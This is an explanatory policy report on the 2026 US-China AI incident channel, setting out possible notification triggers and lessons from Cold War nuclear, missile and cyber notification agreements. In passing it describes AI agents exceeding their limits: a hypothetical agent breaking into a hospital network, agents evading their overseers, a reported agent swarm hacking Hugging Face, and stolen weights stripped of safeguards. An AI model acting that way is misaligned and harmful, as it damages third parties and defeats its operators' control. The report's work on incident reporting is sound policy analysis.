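# Defining Which AI Incidents Two Parties Must Report to Each Other

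## What is an AI incident channel, and what have the United States and China agreed?

An AI incident channel is a standing arrangement by which one party warns another about a serious event involving an artificial intelligence system. The parties can be governments or companies. The event can be an accident, a third party's misuse of a model, or a system acting outside the limits its operator set. In September 2026 the United States and China, whose companies make the most capable AI models, agreed to set up such a channel between their governments. Each government published a single sentence about it, without explaining what counts as an incident, who operates the channel or how quickly a warning must be sent.

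Suppose an AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks on computers by itself) running in an American data centre breaks into a Chinese hospital's network. The hospital's staff can see that the intrusion came from an American address, but they cannot tell whether an intelligence service sent the agent, a criminal rented it or a company lost control of it. Washington could use an incident channel to describe the agent and the networks it might reach next, so that Chinese defenders could disconnect machines before it got to them. Washington could also tell Beijing that nobody had ordered the intrusion.

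AI Safety China, a newsletter that follows the Chinese debate, reported a Chinese scholar's warning that others could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Tsinghua CISS, the security-studies centre of Tsinghua University in Beijing, has published the same concern about AI-enabled cyber incidents. In the Straits Times article *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, Sun Chenghao, a research fellow at that centre, argued that the two sides can start a notification mechanism without trusting each other, as long as they acknowledge that both are vulnerable. That seems right about setting up a channel but less convincing about using one, because a government that distrusts the sender may suspect that "it was an accident" is a cover story.

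### Hotlines, databases and treaties

Some people have likened the new channel to the Cold War "red telephone", as Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The comparison is only partly right, because a leaders' hotline connects heads of government or the officials next to them, who decide for themselves whether to call, usually once a crisis has begun. A notification channel can run at a lower level, between duty officers or technical staff, and a written condition tells them when to send something. Those notifications can then be passed up to leaders. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that word of an incident affecting nuclear command and control should quickly reach both leaders. At the same summit, the two countries also agreed to speed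 up work on military crisis communications, which is a separate track, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

A public incident database serves researchers, regulators and journalists. Its editors collect accounts of AI failures, many from the press, and often add them long after the event. The entries are not meant to stop an attack in progress. A channel, by contrast, carries a private message to one recipient. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that a US-China channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

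An AI incident channel places no limits on what the parties may train, release or use, unlike a treaty limiting AI. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a set of provisional recommendations, distinguishes its proposed channel from such a treaty by making it voluntary, restricting it to technical information about incidents and creating no enforceable commitments. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* likewise leaves red lines and release restrictions until a period of confidence-building has restored some trust. This limited scope probably explains why a US administration that rejects global AI rules could accept a channel at all. But if notices are voluntary, the agreed conditions only describe when a notice would be welcome, and a government can stay silent without breaking the agreement.

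### Triggers

A trigger is the written condition that obliges a party to send a notice. A harm trigger applies only after a specified amount of damage has occurred, such as a given number of deaths or a given financial loss. A precursor trigger applies to an event that makes serious harm more likely, before anyone has suffered it. Commentators have discussed both types for the US-China channel. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that the governments would probably concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, while Triolo thought that an AI agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country was a likely trigger.

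Harm triggers are comparatively easy to apply because officials can count deaths. A notice sent after the deaths may still prevent retaliation or protect other potential victims, but it cannot prevent the damage that triggered it. Precursor triggers give the parties more time to act, but someone has to judge how likely the harm was, often with little information, and the notice may reveal a company's security failure or the abilities of its newest model.

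Theft of model weights is a clear example of a precursor. The weights are the numbers that make up a model, set during training. The theft hurts nobody at first, but anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and try to remove the safeguards its developer added. The frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, would normally be the first to know about the theft, and its government might find out much later or never.

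The same example shows that a trigger can affect the two parties unequally. A trigger for stolen weights would presumably apply to American companies more often than Chinese ones, because Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their strongest models, and nobody needs to steal published weights. *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reports an interview in which US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained about this practice, saying that models "80%, 90% as powerful" as American ones could go anywhere in the world without guardrails.

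### Talks before the channel, 2024 to summer 2026

The United States and China had tried an AI dialogue once before. They decided in November 2023 to hold formal talks, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). The delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Yang Tao of the Chinese foreign ministry chaired the meeting with Seth Center of the State Department and Tarun Chhabra of the White House's National Security Council, according to a Chinese account published by Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. Geopolitechs found very limited consensus and no agreement. Sandia, a US government laboratory, called the outcomes modest.

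The two governments seem to have wanted different things from the Geneva talks. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China treated the talks largely as another way to steady the relationship, as it had treated climate talks, while the United States wanted a specialised forum for managing risk. An incident channel can serve either purpose. Regular meetings may be enough to steady the relationship, but managing risk requires someone to be available to respond at any hour.

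In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, published before the new dialogue, called this the only concrete AI understanding between the two countries up to then. It was a statement of restraint and gave neither side anything to report to the other. The Geneva talks lapsed after the US administration changed, mainly because of how Washington had staffed them, according to Asia Society.

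The United States and China returned to the subject when Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) described a consensus on "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun added that the two presidents had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, as Xinhua reported in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reported that both governments were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI.

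Little was formal at that stage, and events that summer both encouraged and hindered cooperation. In July a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models, and calls for common safety standards grew. On 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by collecting their output. China called the accusation groundless. The Straits Times described both events as background to the talks that followed.

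### The September 2026 agreement

Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York shortly before Xi's state visit. On 20 September, Bessent told reporters that the AI dialogue now existed, that its next meeting might come in about two months, and that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. He did not explain how the system would work. The Chinese side confirmed in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) that the teams had discussed AI during their trade consultations.

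The White House published its fact sheet late on 25 September, and China's cabinet, the State Council, followed on 26 September. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quoted the relevant sentences of both, so readers can compare the wording.

| Point | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | "The two countries established" it | "The two sides agree[d] on the establishment" of it |
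| Its name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Its purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

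The most obvious difference is that the American text uses "super intelligence" (SI), the Trump administration's term for artificial intelligence in general, while the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. Berkowitz reported the White House's claim that both sides had agreed to use the American term. For now the difference is mostly stylistic, but it could affect scope if anyone later read "SI" in its older sense of a machine far more intelligent than people. The Chinese text would then cover an accident with an ordinary model, but the American text would not. The texts also differ in saying "by" or "in" November, which looks trivial.

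The similarities between the two texts matter more for the channel. Both governments wrote "communication channel", and neither mentioned notifying, alerting or warning. A channel that officials used only to answer each other's questions after a press report would satisfy that wording. A week later, Bessent told Axios, a US news outlet, that he planned to propose a notification process and thought Beijing would agree, which suggests that the duty to notify was still unsettled. He may have been speaking loosely about a proposal he had already made, but his remark fits the published sentences, in which the governments agree on a channel without any obligation to use it.

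Bessent also told Axios that the September talks had covered uncontrolled AI agents and non-state actors who use AI for cyber or biological threats. On 28 September, a reporter asked Guo whether a dialogue between two countries was enough to govern AI worldwide. According to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), Guo answered that China would keep talking to the United States and that the United Nations should remain the main channel for global governance.

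### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

The fullest American description came on 10 November, in a speech that Bessent prepared for the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. According to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), the two sides would exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. They would also set up a direct channel so that either nation could promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying the aim was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

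The word "alert" and the phrase about "its models" are new compared with the September texts. The phrase ties a notice to the model's nationality, which covers the invented hospital case above. It fits less well when a criminal in a third country runs a Chinese model whose weights are public, because the Chinese government and the developer may both be unaware of it. The speech also committed only the speaker's side. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), China's public summary did not list model testing or human authority among the subjects of the dialogue.

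Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to advanced chips despite Chinese objections. According to the Chinese account carried by Global Times (2026), Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. Trump used the summit to oppose global regulation that might hold AI back, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

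But a day later, back at the White House, Trump announced that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails, the two of us". In *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), a report carried by KJZZ, the US broadcaster NPR found no details about what the guardrails would contain, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

Bessent said on television the same day that the presidents had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. If it holds, that would go well beyond the 2024 nuclear statement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks included it. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, found only the general phrase about human control in the Chinese foreign ministry's account, with no limits on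 military systems. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Guardrails and human control are promises about conduct and do not specify which events officials must report.

### The November session and the Miami summit

Both governments had promised another exchange in November. EconoTimes reported that they had still not announced a date as of 17 November. The Taiwanese outlet UDN then reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had confirmed a session for 27 November and that their trade negotiators were preparing for it online and in person. UDN counted the September talks under He and Bessent as the first session. It is not clear whether the second took place on that date or what it produced.

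As of early December, the next occasion for talks was the G20 summit at Trump's resort near Miami. *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), a preview for German investors that drew on the South China Morning Post, said Trump and Xi would meet on 14 and 15 December to discuss subjects including AI regulation, trade and Taiwan. Britain takes over the G20 presidency at the summit. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants an international AI safety "pact" by the Manchester summit in November 2027, but Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek retelling of a Politico analysis, predicted that he would start with private conversations and avoid any major move in Miami.

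### What the governments have left out

No published text defines which incidents trigger a notice, and the available descriptions differ. In September Bessent spoke of incidents that could threaten national security. The two official texts refer only to "incidents", Bessent's November speech refers to "serious incidents", and UDN described a channel for major AI emergencies. A minor breach of a foreign company's website would count under the official wording but probably not under the others. EconoTimes cited Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries lack shared criteria for when an incident warrants a notice and a common understanding of how to respond to one. Without shared criteria, officials on each side would have to guess which incidents the other expects them to report, and might mistake a good-faith decision not to report for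 concealment.

The two countries also have not named who will operate the channel. The Geneva talks lapsed largely over staffing. The present dialogue is led by a treasury secretary and a vice premier who deal with each other mainly on trade, and several suspensions in the US-China trade truce expire on 10 January 2027, so a tariff dispute could quickly disrupt the AI talks. Triolo suggested to VOA that dedicated technical staff could run the channel from existing AI safety institutes or new regulatory bodies. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, recommended regular meetings with a narrow scope, modeled on the two countries' consultations about safety at sea, so that lines of communication exist before a crisis.

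The only deadline in Bessent's speech is the word "promptly." EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) found neither a start date for the channel in the speech nor an explanation of how the two governments would handle an alert. A working deadline needs a number of hours and an event that starts the count, such as a company first suspecting a breach.

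Neither official sentence mentions the companies, and The Straits Times named private-sector involvement as a missing element. This is a large omission because the companies hold the logs and usually learn of an incident first, and a government cannot report an incident it has not been told about. For this reason, Triolo put domestic rules first in the sequence. Each government would have to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents before the two could agree on a threshold for telling each other.

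## How did earlier agreements define what must be reported, and were they used?

Governments have written notification triggers for more than fifty years, mostly for nuclear weapons, missiles and power plants. Some triggers are simple enough for a duty officer to apply alone, such as the planned launch of a long-range missile. Others contain phrases like "could create a risk", which officials have to interpret during an emergency. The record of how these triggers were used is incomplete because governments seldom publish their notices and almost never explain why they did not send one.

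### The 1971 Accident Measures Agreement

On 30 September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War (the Accident Measures Agreement). The commentary in the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971) explains that the agreement was needed because, despite elaborate precautions, a technical fault, a human error, a misinterpreted incident or an unauthorised act could start a nuclear war. Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War* summarises the main duties. The notification clauses cover four events.

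| Event | Further condition | What officials must judge |
|---|---|---|
| An accidental, unauthorised or other unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation | It could create a risk of nuclear war | Whether a detonation was possible, and how the other side might react |
| Missile-warning systems detect unidentified objects | Same | How long to keep trying to identify the object first |
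| Signs of interference with warning systems or their communications | Same | Whether a fault is sabotage or a breakdown |
| A planned missile launch beyond national territory and towards the other party | None | Very little |

The first three require immediate notice, though the agreement sets no deadline in minutes or hours. The launch clause requires advance notice.

The word "unexplained" is probably the most useful one for an AI channel, because a government does not have to know the cause before it sends a notice. In the first hours of an accident, commanders may know only that something has exploded. A developer whose agent turns up on a foreign network would be in much the same position. If a trigger covered only confirmed malfunctions, the developer could wait to report until its investigation had finished.

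The condition about nuclear war is harder to apply. The government with the faulty weapon has to estimate how frightened the other government would be, and officials who are sure of their own peaceful intentions could easily conclude that there is no danger. The condition sets a low bar for probability ("could") but a very high one for severity, so it does not cover an accident that contaminates a stretch of coast but could not plausibly lead to war.

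Another weakness is that the two warning-system clauses covered only the kinds of failure the negotiators expected. On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command displayed a massive Soviet attack because a training scenario had got into the live warning system. American officers recognised the mistake within minutes, and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, later complained to President Jimmy Carter. The false alarm was very close to what the negotiators had feared, but on a literal reading neither clause applied, because the warning sensors had not detected any unidentified object and nobody had tried to interfere with them. A list of AI incidents could easily have the same kind of gap.

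As a fallback, the agreement allows either side to inform the other, or ask it for information, in other situations involving unexplained nuclear incidents if it believes this would help to avert war. Neither side is required to do so, but the provision gives a worried government a recognised way to ask a question without making an accusation.

### The 1988 launch notices

In 1971 the two countries agreed to announce only missile launches that would leave their own territory in the other's direction. They adopted a much simpler rule in *Notifications of Launches of Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles and Submarine-launched Ballistic Missiles* (1988). Each side must give at least 24 hours' notice of the planned date, launch area and impact area of any launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. Because the rule covers any such launch, the two sides no longer had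 to argue about direction and distance, and an officer needs to know only the type of missile and the date. A notice remains valid for four days from the launch date it gives, so a short delay does not require a second notice.

Missile test notices can be this precise because the sender plans the test, which leaves time to write the message, and because other countries can see the launch. Both superpowers had satellites that detected the heat of a rocket's exhaust, so a missing notice would have been obvious within minutes of the launch, and the parties hardly needed inspectors to check compliance.

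The United States and the Soviet Union also agreed on the rule quickly. According to a statement in the Reagan Library (1988), their negotiators had already drafted very similar language for START, the strategic arms reduction treaty then under negotiation. In mid-May 1988 the United States proposed moving the launch provision into a separate agreement, which the two governments signed on 31 May.

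This separation probably helped the notices survive. START expired in 2009. Russia suspended its participation in the successor treaty, New START, in February 2023, and that treaty expired in February 2026. But Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation*, published in May 2026, reports that US-Russian launch notices continue "to this day". This is a good reason to give any US-China agreement on AI notices its own text, so that it does not lapse with a tariff truce.

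Other countries have copied the rule. Pacific Forum lists similar agreements between Russia and China and between India and Pakistan. Some governments also send launch notices though no treaty requires it. The Moscow Times' *US Agrees to Announce Missile Launches* reports that in 2010 the United States decided to notify other nations before most of its ballistic missile tests and satellite launches, partly to encourage Moscow to reciprocate. Russia had provided such notices voluntarily for years. An undated Ukrainian report, Kurs' *USA and 40 other states urge advance warning of intercontinental missile launches*, describes a joint appeal by 41 countries for the same 24 hours' notice, so 24 hours seems to have become something of a norm.

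The 1988 rule is precise, but it requires a day's notice, so it covers planned tests, which are mostly harmless, and not accidents. A missile launched by mistake comes under the 1971 agreement, whose conditions are vaguer. Drafters of an AI channel may face the same trade-off, because scheduled events are the easiest to define in advance, and the serious incidents of summer 2026 were not scheduled.

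Planned notices are still useful because they keep the channel in use. Both superpowers regularly launched missiles for testing and training, so their duty officers had real messages to send and receive. A channel that carries only serious AI incidents could sit idle for months, and its operators might not discover a broken link or an outdated telephone number until the day they need it. Regular test messages would be an easy way to find such faults earlier.

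### Chernobyl and the Early Notification Convention

Reactor 4 at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded early on 26 April 1986. No multilateral treaty obliged the Soviet Union to tell its neighbours, and it did not. Sweden found out from its own instruments. *Chernobyl* (1986), by the Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection, describes how this happened almost hour by hour.

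At about 10 a.m. on 28 April, the institute learned that radiation monitors at the gate of the Forsmark power plant had sounded as employees were leaving after crossing open ground. Forsmark's staff found nothing abnormal inside the reactor buildings or in the stack emissions, but they declared an alert and evacuated everyone who was not immediately needed. Reports of raised radiation then came in from a research centre 200 kilometres down the coast, and from Finland and Denmark.

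At 12.15 the news reached Sweden's National Defence Research Institute, which ran a network of very sensitive air samplers to check compliance with bans on nuclear tests. Scientists analysed the latest filter from Stockholm and could tell from the ratios of radioactive substances that a reactor accident had happened somewhere. That morning's wind calculations traced the air back to Latvia, Lithuania, Belarus and Ukraine. This ruled out all the Swedish reactors and left five Soviet sites as possible sources, including Chernobyl. The radiation institute had this answer at around 1 p.m., three hours after the first report from Forsmark.

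Soviet officials denied for six hours that anything had gone wrong, according to Time. At 9 p.m., more than two and a half days after the explosion, a newsreader on Moscow television read a four-sentence statement, which said that an accident had damaged one of Chernobyl's reactors and that the government had set up a commission. It did not mention any release of radiation.

Prompt notice would have spared the Swedes much guesswork. They first suspected their own plant, and that afternoon they sent up fighter aircraft to sample the air, partly to rule out the remote possibility that a reactor-powered satellite had fallen to Earth. According to the Swedish chronology, radiation had begun to rise on 27 April at some of the country's 25 continuous monitoring stations, but staff began collecting the stations' data systematically only on the 28th, after the alarm at Forsmark. A developer could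 likewise have an agent's misbehaviour in its logs for a day or more before anyone looked.

Governments responded to the delay by negotiating and adopting a convention on early notification within six months of the accident (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, 2019). It entered into force on 27 October 1986, and the agency's page on the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* now lists 133 parties, including several international organisations.

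### "Radiological safety significance"

Article 1 of the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) sets out what triggers the duty to notify. The wording below comes from the Centre for International Law's unofficial copy.

- The accident must involve facilities or activities of a state, or of "persons or legal entities under its jurisdiction or control". A government therefore has to report accidents at private companies as well as its own. An AI channel would need something similar, since companies run nearly all the relevant systems.
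- A release of radioactive material "occurs or is likely to occur". The second half makes this a precursor trigger, because a government has to send a notice before anything has escaped if an escape is likely.
- The release "has resulted or may result" in material crossing a border. An accident whose effects will certainly stay at home does not count, however many people it injures there.
- The release across the border "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The Convention does not define this phrase anywhere.

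An accident must meet all of these conditions, and the government that had the accident decides whether it does. If the government decides that it does, Article 2 requires the government to notify the affected states "forthwith", either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body for nuclear safety and safeguards. The list of what is covered runs from reactors to medical isotopes but leaves out nuclear weapons. Under Article 3, governments "may" report other nuclear accidents.

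The last condition is the weak one because states can disagree about how little fallout counts as significant, as Sweden's experience in 1986 shows. Around Gävle and Sundsvall, fallout from Chernobyl left more than 100 times as much caesium on the ground as the average from all past weapons tests. Sweden kept dairy cows indoors in places and discarded some mutton. But its authorities never thought iodine tablets necessary and did not advise even pregnant women or children to stay indoors. Almost everyone would call Chernobyl significant for Sweden, but if the fallout had been a tenth as heavy, a government anxious to avoid embarrassment could have called it insignificant without obviously acting in bad faith.

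The IAEA made the phrase workable without amending the treaty. Its operations manual for emergency communication relies on emergency classes that plant operators already declare for their own purposes. The lowest is an alert, which calls for staff to assess and limit a problem. A facility emergency calls for protective measures at the plant, and a site area emergency also calls for preparations nearby. A general emergency is a release, or a substantial risk of one, that requires protecting people outside the plant. Operators choose the class by comparing instrument readings and plant conditions with preset levels. An operator that has lost the ability to cool its reactor core can therefore declare a general emergency without having to interpret "significance", and the manual specifies what the national contact point should then send.

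The legal phrase stays broad, and a technical document lists the observable conditions that satisfy it. Specialists can revise that document without reopening the treaty. The World Health Organization's International Health Regulations handle a similar problem with a set of questions for health officials. The idea seems attractive for AI, and frontier developers already have internal severity levels. But reactor operators around the world measure the same physical quantities in the same units, whereas each AI developer has written its own levels, so "critical" would not yet mean the same thing for an American incident as for a Chinese one.

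Emergency classes also do not make a government report an incident it prefers to keep quiet about. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across much of Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that does not occur in nature. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel, but Russia denied that its plant was responsible. The concentrations in Europe were too low to threaten anyone's health, so there may have been no duty to notify, since a release that harms nobody abroad may have no radiological safety significance there. Russia's neighbours still wanted to know what had happened, but Article 2 gave them no clear right to be told.

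### India, Pakistan and the missile of March 2022

India and Pakistan borrowed from both traditions when they signed an agreement on nuclear-weapon accidents on 21 February 2007. The agreement was meant to stop one side from mistaking an accidental detonation for a deliberate attack, according to *Cooperative measures to support the Indo-Pak Agreement Reducing Risk from Accidents*, a study by an Indian and a Pakistani analyst.

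Article 2 of the *Agreement between the Republic of India and the Islamic Republic of Pakistan* (India's Ministry of External Affairs) requires the parties to notify each other "immediately" of an accident relating to nuclear weapons that could create a risk of radioactive fallout "with adverse consequences for both sides", or a risk of nuclear war. The nuclear war criterion follows the 1971 agreement. A further paragraph limits the duty to accidents that may cause a transboundary release of radiological safety significance, as in the 1986 Convention, or that may "have security implication for the other Party".

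This combination of conditions is clumsy. On a strict reading, fallout that harms only Pakistan does not have adverse consequences for both sides. "Security implication" is so broad that it could cover nearly any accident with a nuclear weapon, so the paragraph meant to limit reporting might barely limit it. Every part of the reporting trigger also depends on the opening words, "accident relating to nuclear weapons".

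Those opening words mattered fifteen years later, when an Indian missile with no warhead flew into Pakistan on 9 March 2022 and crashed near the town of Mian Channu, killing nobody. Pakistan's military announced the intrusion the next day. On 11 March, India's defence ministry said a technical malfunction during routine maintenance had caused the accidental firing. Pakistan complained that India had not told it at once. In August, India's air force identified the weapon as a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile, and blamed three officers for departing from procedure. The government dismissed them.

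India and Pakistan had several texts that might have applied.

| Text | Events it covers | Did it cover the missile? |
|---|---|---|
| Lahore memorandum, 1999 | Accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incidents that could create a risk of fallout or nuclear war | Arguably, if an unexpected missile could start a war |
| Missile-test agreement, 2005 | Planned flight tests of ballistic missiles | No. It was a cruise missile, and nobody had planned the launch |
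| Nuclear-accident agreement, 2007 | Accidents relating to nuclear weapons | Probably not, as the missile had no nuclear warhead |

The 2005 agreement commits both sides to announce ballistic missile tests in a structured format, according to an answer India's Ministry of External Affairs gave in parliament. It works much like the US-Soviet rule of 1988 and has the same gap.

The 2007 agreement failed because only India knew what the missile was carrying, and that determined whether the agreement applied. Pakistani officers could see a fast object crossing the border but could not tell that it had no warhead, and the danger of retaliation came from what they could see. The older Lahore memorandum, a political commitment cited in the preamble of the 2007 agreement, used the broader word "incident" and would have been easier to apply.

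An AI trigger could contain the same flaw. Suppose the United States had to report only intrusions by agents that had escaped their operator's control. If an American company deliberately ran a test and a configuration mistake let the agent onto a Chinese network, U.S. officials might decide that no loss of control had occurred. Chinese defenders would see the same attack either way. Defining at least some triggers by what the other side can observe would be safer.

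The 2007 agreement may not have been in force when the missile flew. It ran for five years at a time, and each extension needed both governments' consent. They agreed to extend it from 2017 to 2022, according to Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *India responds positively to Pakistan's proposal for extension in the bilateral Agreement* (2017). If the terms ran from the date of signature, that extension ended about two weeks before the missile flew, and it is unclear whether the two countries had renewed the agreement by then. The 2005 agreement avoids this problem because it renews automatically every five years unless one of the parties decides otherwise, according to the text in the Stimson Center's *Agreement Between India And Pakistan On Pre-Notification Of Flight Testing*.

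### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to open a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in each capital. Officers staff the centres around the clock and exchange written messages in agreed formats, but they do not negotiate. The centres began with a short list of duties, and the text in United Nations records names the launch notices from the 1971 agreement and similar notices from a 1972 agreement on incidents at sea. Either side could also send other messages as a gesture of goodwill, and both governments later added new treaties to the centres' work.

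Most of the notifications have been routine. The two sides exchanged more than 25,000 under New START alone between 2011 and early 2023, largely about the movement and status of missiles and bombers. These figures are weak evidence of how the centres perform in a crisis, but they do show that hostile governments can keep notifying each other steadily when an agreement specifies which events to report.

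On 21 November 2024, Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The 1988 agreement covers only intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles, so it did not require Russia to notify the United States, but Russia did so anyway. The Pentagon confirmed that it had received a brief warning through the risk-reduction channel, and a Kremlin spokesman said it was sent 30 minutes before the launch. Without the warning, American officers might have had to work out from their sensors alone whether the missile was nuclear and where it was heading. Russia had its own reasons to avoid a misunderstanding, and the link and message format already existed.

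The centres took on cyber incidents in June 2013, when Presidents Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin agreed to use the link for urgent messages about incidents of national security concern. A government could use it to ask whether the other knew about an attack that seemed to come from the other's territory. The presidents also set up an exchange of technical data between the two countries' computer emergency teams, and a telephone line between senior officials. These arrangements are the closest precedent for an AI channel, but the presidents did not publish a list of incidents that either side had to report, or a threshold of damage.

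The best-known use of these links for a cyber incident was an accusation. In October 2016 the United States warned Russia against using hackers to disrupt the American presidential election. Accounts differ on which link carried the warning. Russia Matters says that Obama used the leaders' hotline, while American press reports at the time said a message went over the cyber link between the risk-reduction centres. Russia denied interfering. Neither government is publicly known to have used the 2013 arrangement to volunteer that one of its own cyber operations, or a criminal on its territory, had gone out of control. Such messages would be secret, so the lack of public evidence proves little. Still, without a trigger that obliges the responsible side to speak first, a cyber channel could easily become a place for the victim to complain.

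Even a correct notice can fail inside the receiving government. Norway told Russia and other countries in advance that it would launch a scientific rocket in January 1995. The notice met any sensible reporting trigger and deadline, but it did not reach the Russian radar crews. They saw a rocket that resembled a missile from an American submarine, and the alarm went up to President Boris Yeltsin, whose nuclear briefcase was activated before officers concluded that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

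### American calls to Beijing

The United States has less experience of this kind with China, and much of it is discouraging. On 1 April 2001 a US Navy EP-3 surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and the American aircraft made an emergency landing on the island with 24 people aboard. The US ambassador, Joseph Prueher, a retired admiral who knew Chinese commanders personally, tried for hours to reach someone in authority, but nobody took his calls.

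The two countries have since opened a direct line between their defence ministries, and in November 2014 signed two memoranda on military activities. One concerned safe behaviour when ships and aircraft meet. The other set up a mechanism for notifying each other of major military activities, with annexes on policy announcements, such as new defence strategies, and on observing exercises. The notices are voluntary, and neither memorandum obliged either side to report an accident. The subjects in the annexes are also easy to disclose, because a government chooses when to publish a strategy and whom to invite to an exercise.

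On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Lloyd Austin, the US defence secretary, immediately asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart, and Beijing refused. China's defence ministry later said that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. Unlike in 2001, the line worked, and the officials at the other end knew who was calling and why. They declined because taking the call would have sent a political message they did not want to send.

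China does sometimes send warnings. In September 2024 it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific, its first such test over that ocean in decades, and the Pentagon said it had received some advance notice, although no US-China agreement required any. The test was planned and American sensors could detect the missile, so China had the same reasons to announce it that Moscow and Washington have had since 1988.

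The refused calls suggest that the 2026 AI channel should let a party give notice without a conversation. A written message in a fixed format, sent to a staffed office, places much less demand on the receiver than a telephone call between ministers. The duty officer only has to acknowledge the message, which does not concede anything about fault. The Early Notification Convention partly provides for this by requiring contact points that are "available continuously". It is hard to predict from this record whether Beijing would staff such an office during a quarrel over Taiwan or chips.

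### Events with no outside trace

The strongest notification agreements concern events that other countries can detect for themselves. A government that expects others to find out has a good reason to report first. Rocket launches give off heat, and damaged reactors send radioactive particles downwind. In 1986 the Soviet Union could keep the Chernobyl accident secret only until the wind carried particles to Sweden, and it then denied the accident for six hours.

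Much AI activity leaves no trace comparable to that of a missile launch. Satellite images can show a data centre and help analysts estimate its power supply, but they cannot show whether the computers inside are running a chatbot or an agent that has evaded its overseers. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so nothing is visibly missing. If a company finds that a model behaved dangerously in an internal test, the only evidence may be in the company's own records. An AI agreement modelled on the 1988 launch notices could be worded just as clearly, but the parties would have no equivalent of the satellites that made those notices enforceable.

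Some AI incidents do reach outsiders. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 acted on another company's systems, where the victim could look for traces. Such intrusions are AI's closest equivalent to fallout crossing a border, but their source is harder to identify. Swedish scientists could tell a reactor accident from a bomb by the chemistry of a filter, and could trace the wind back to a handful of possible sites within hours. The victim of an AI intrusion may find only the internet address of a rented server, and an attacker can choose a misleading address.

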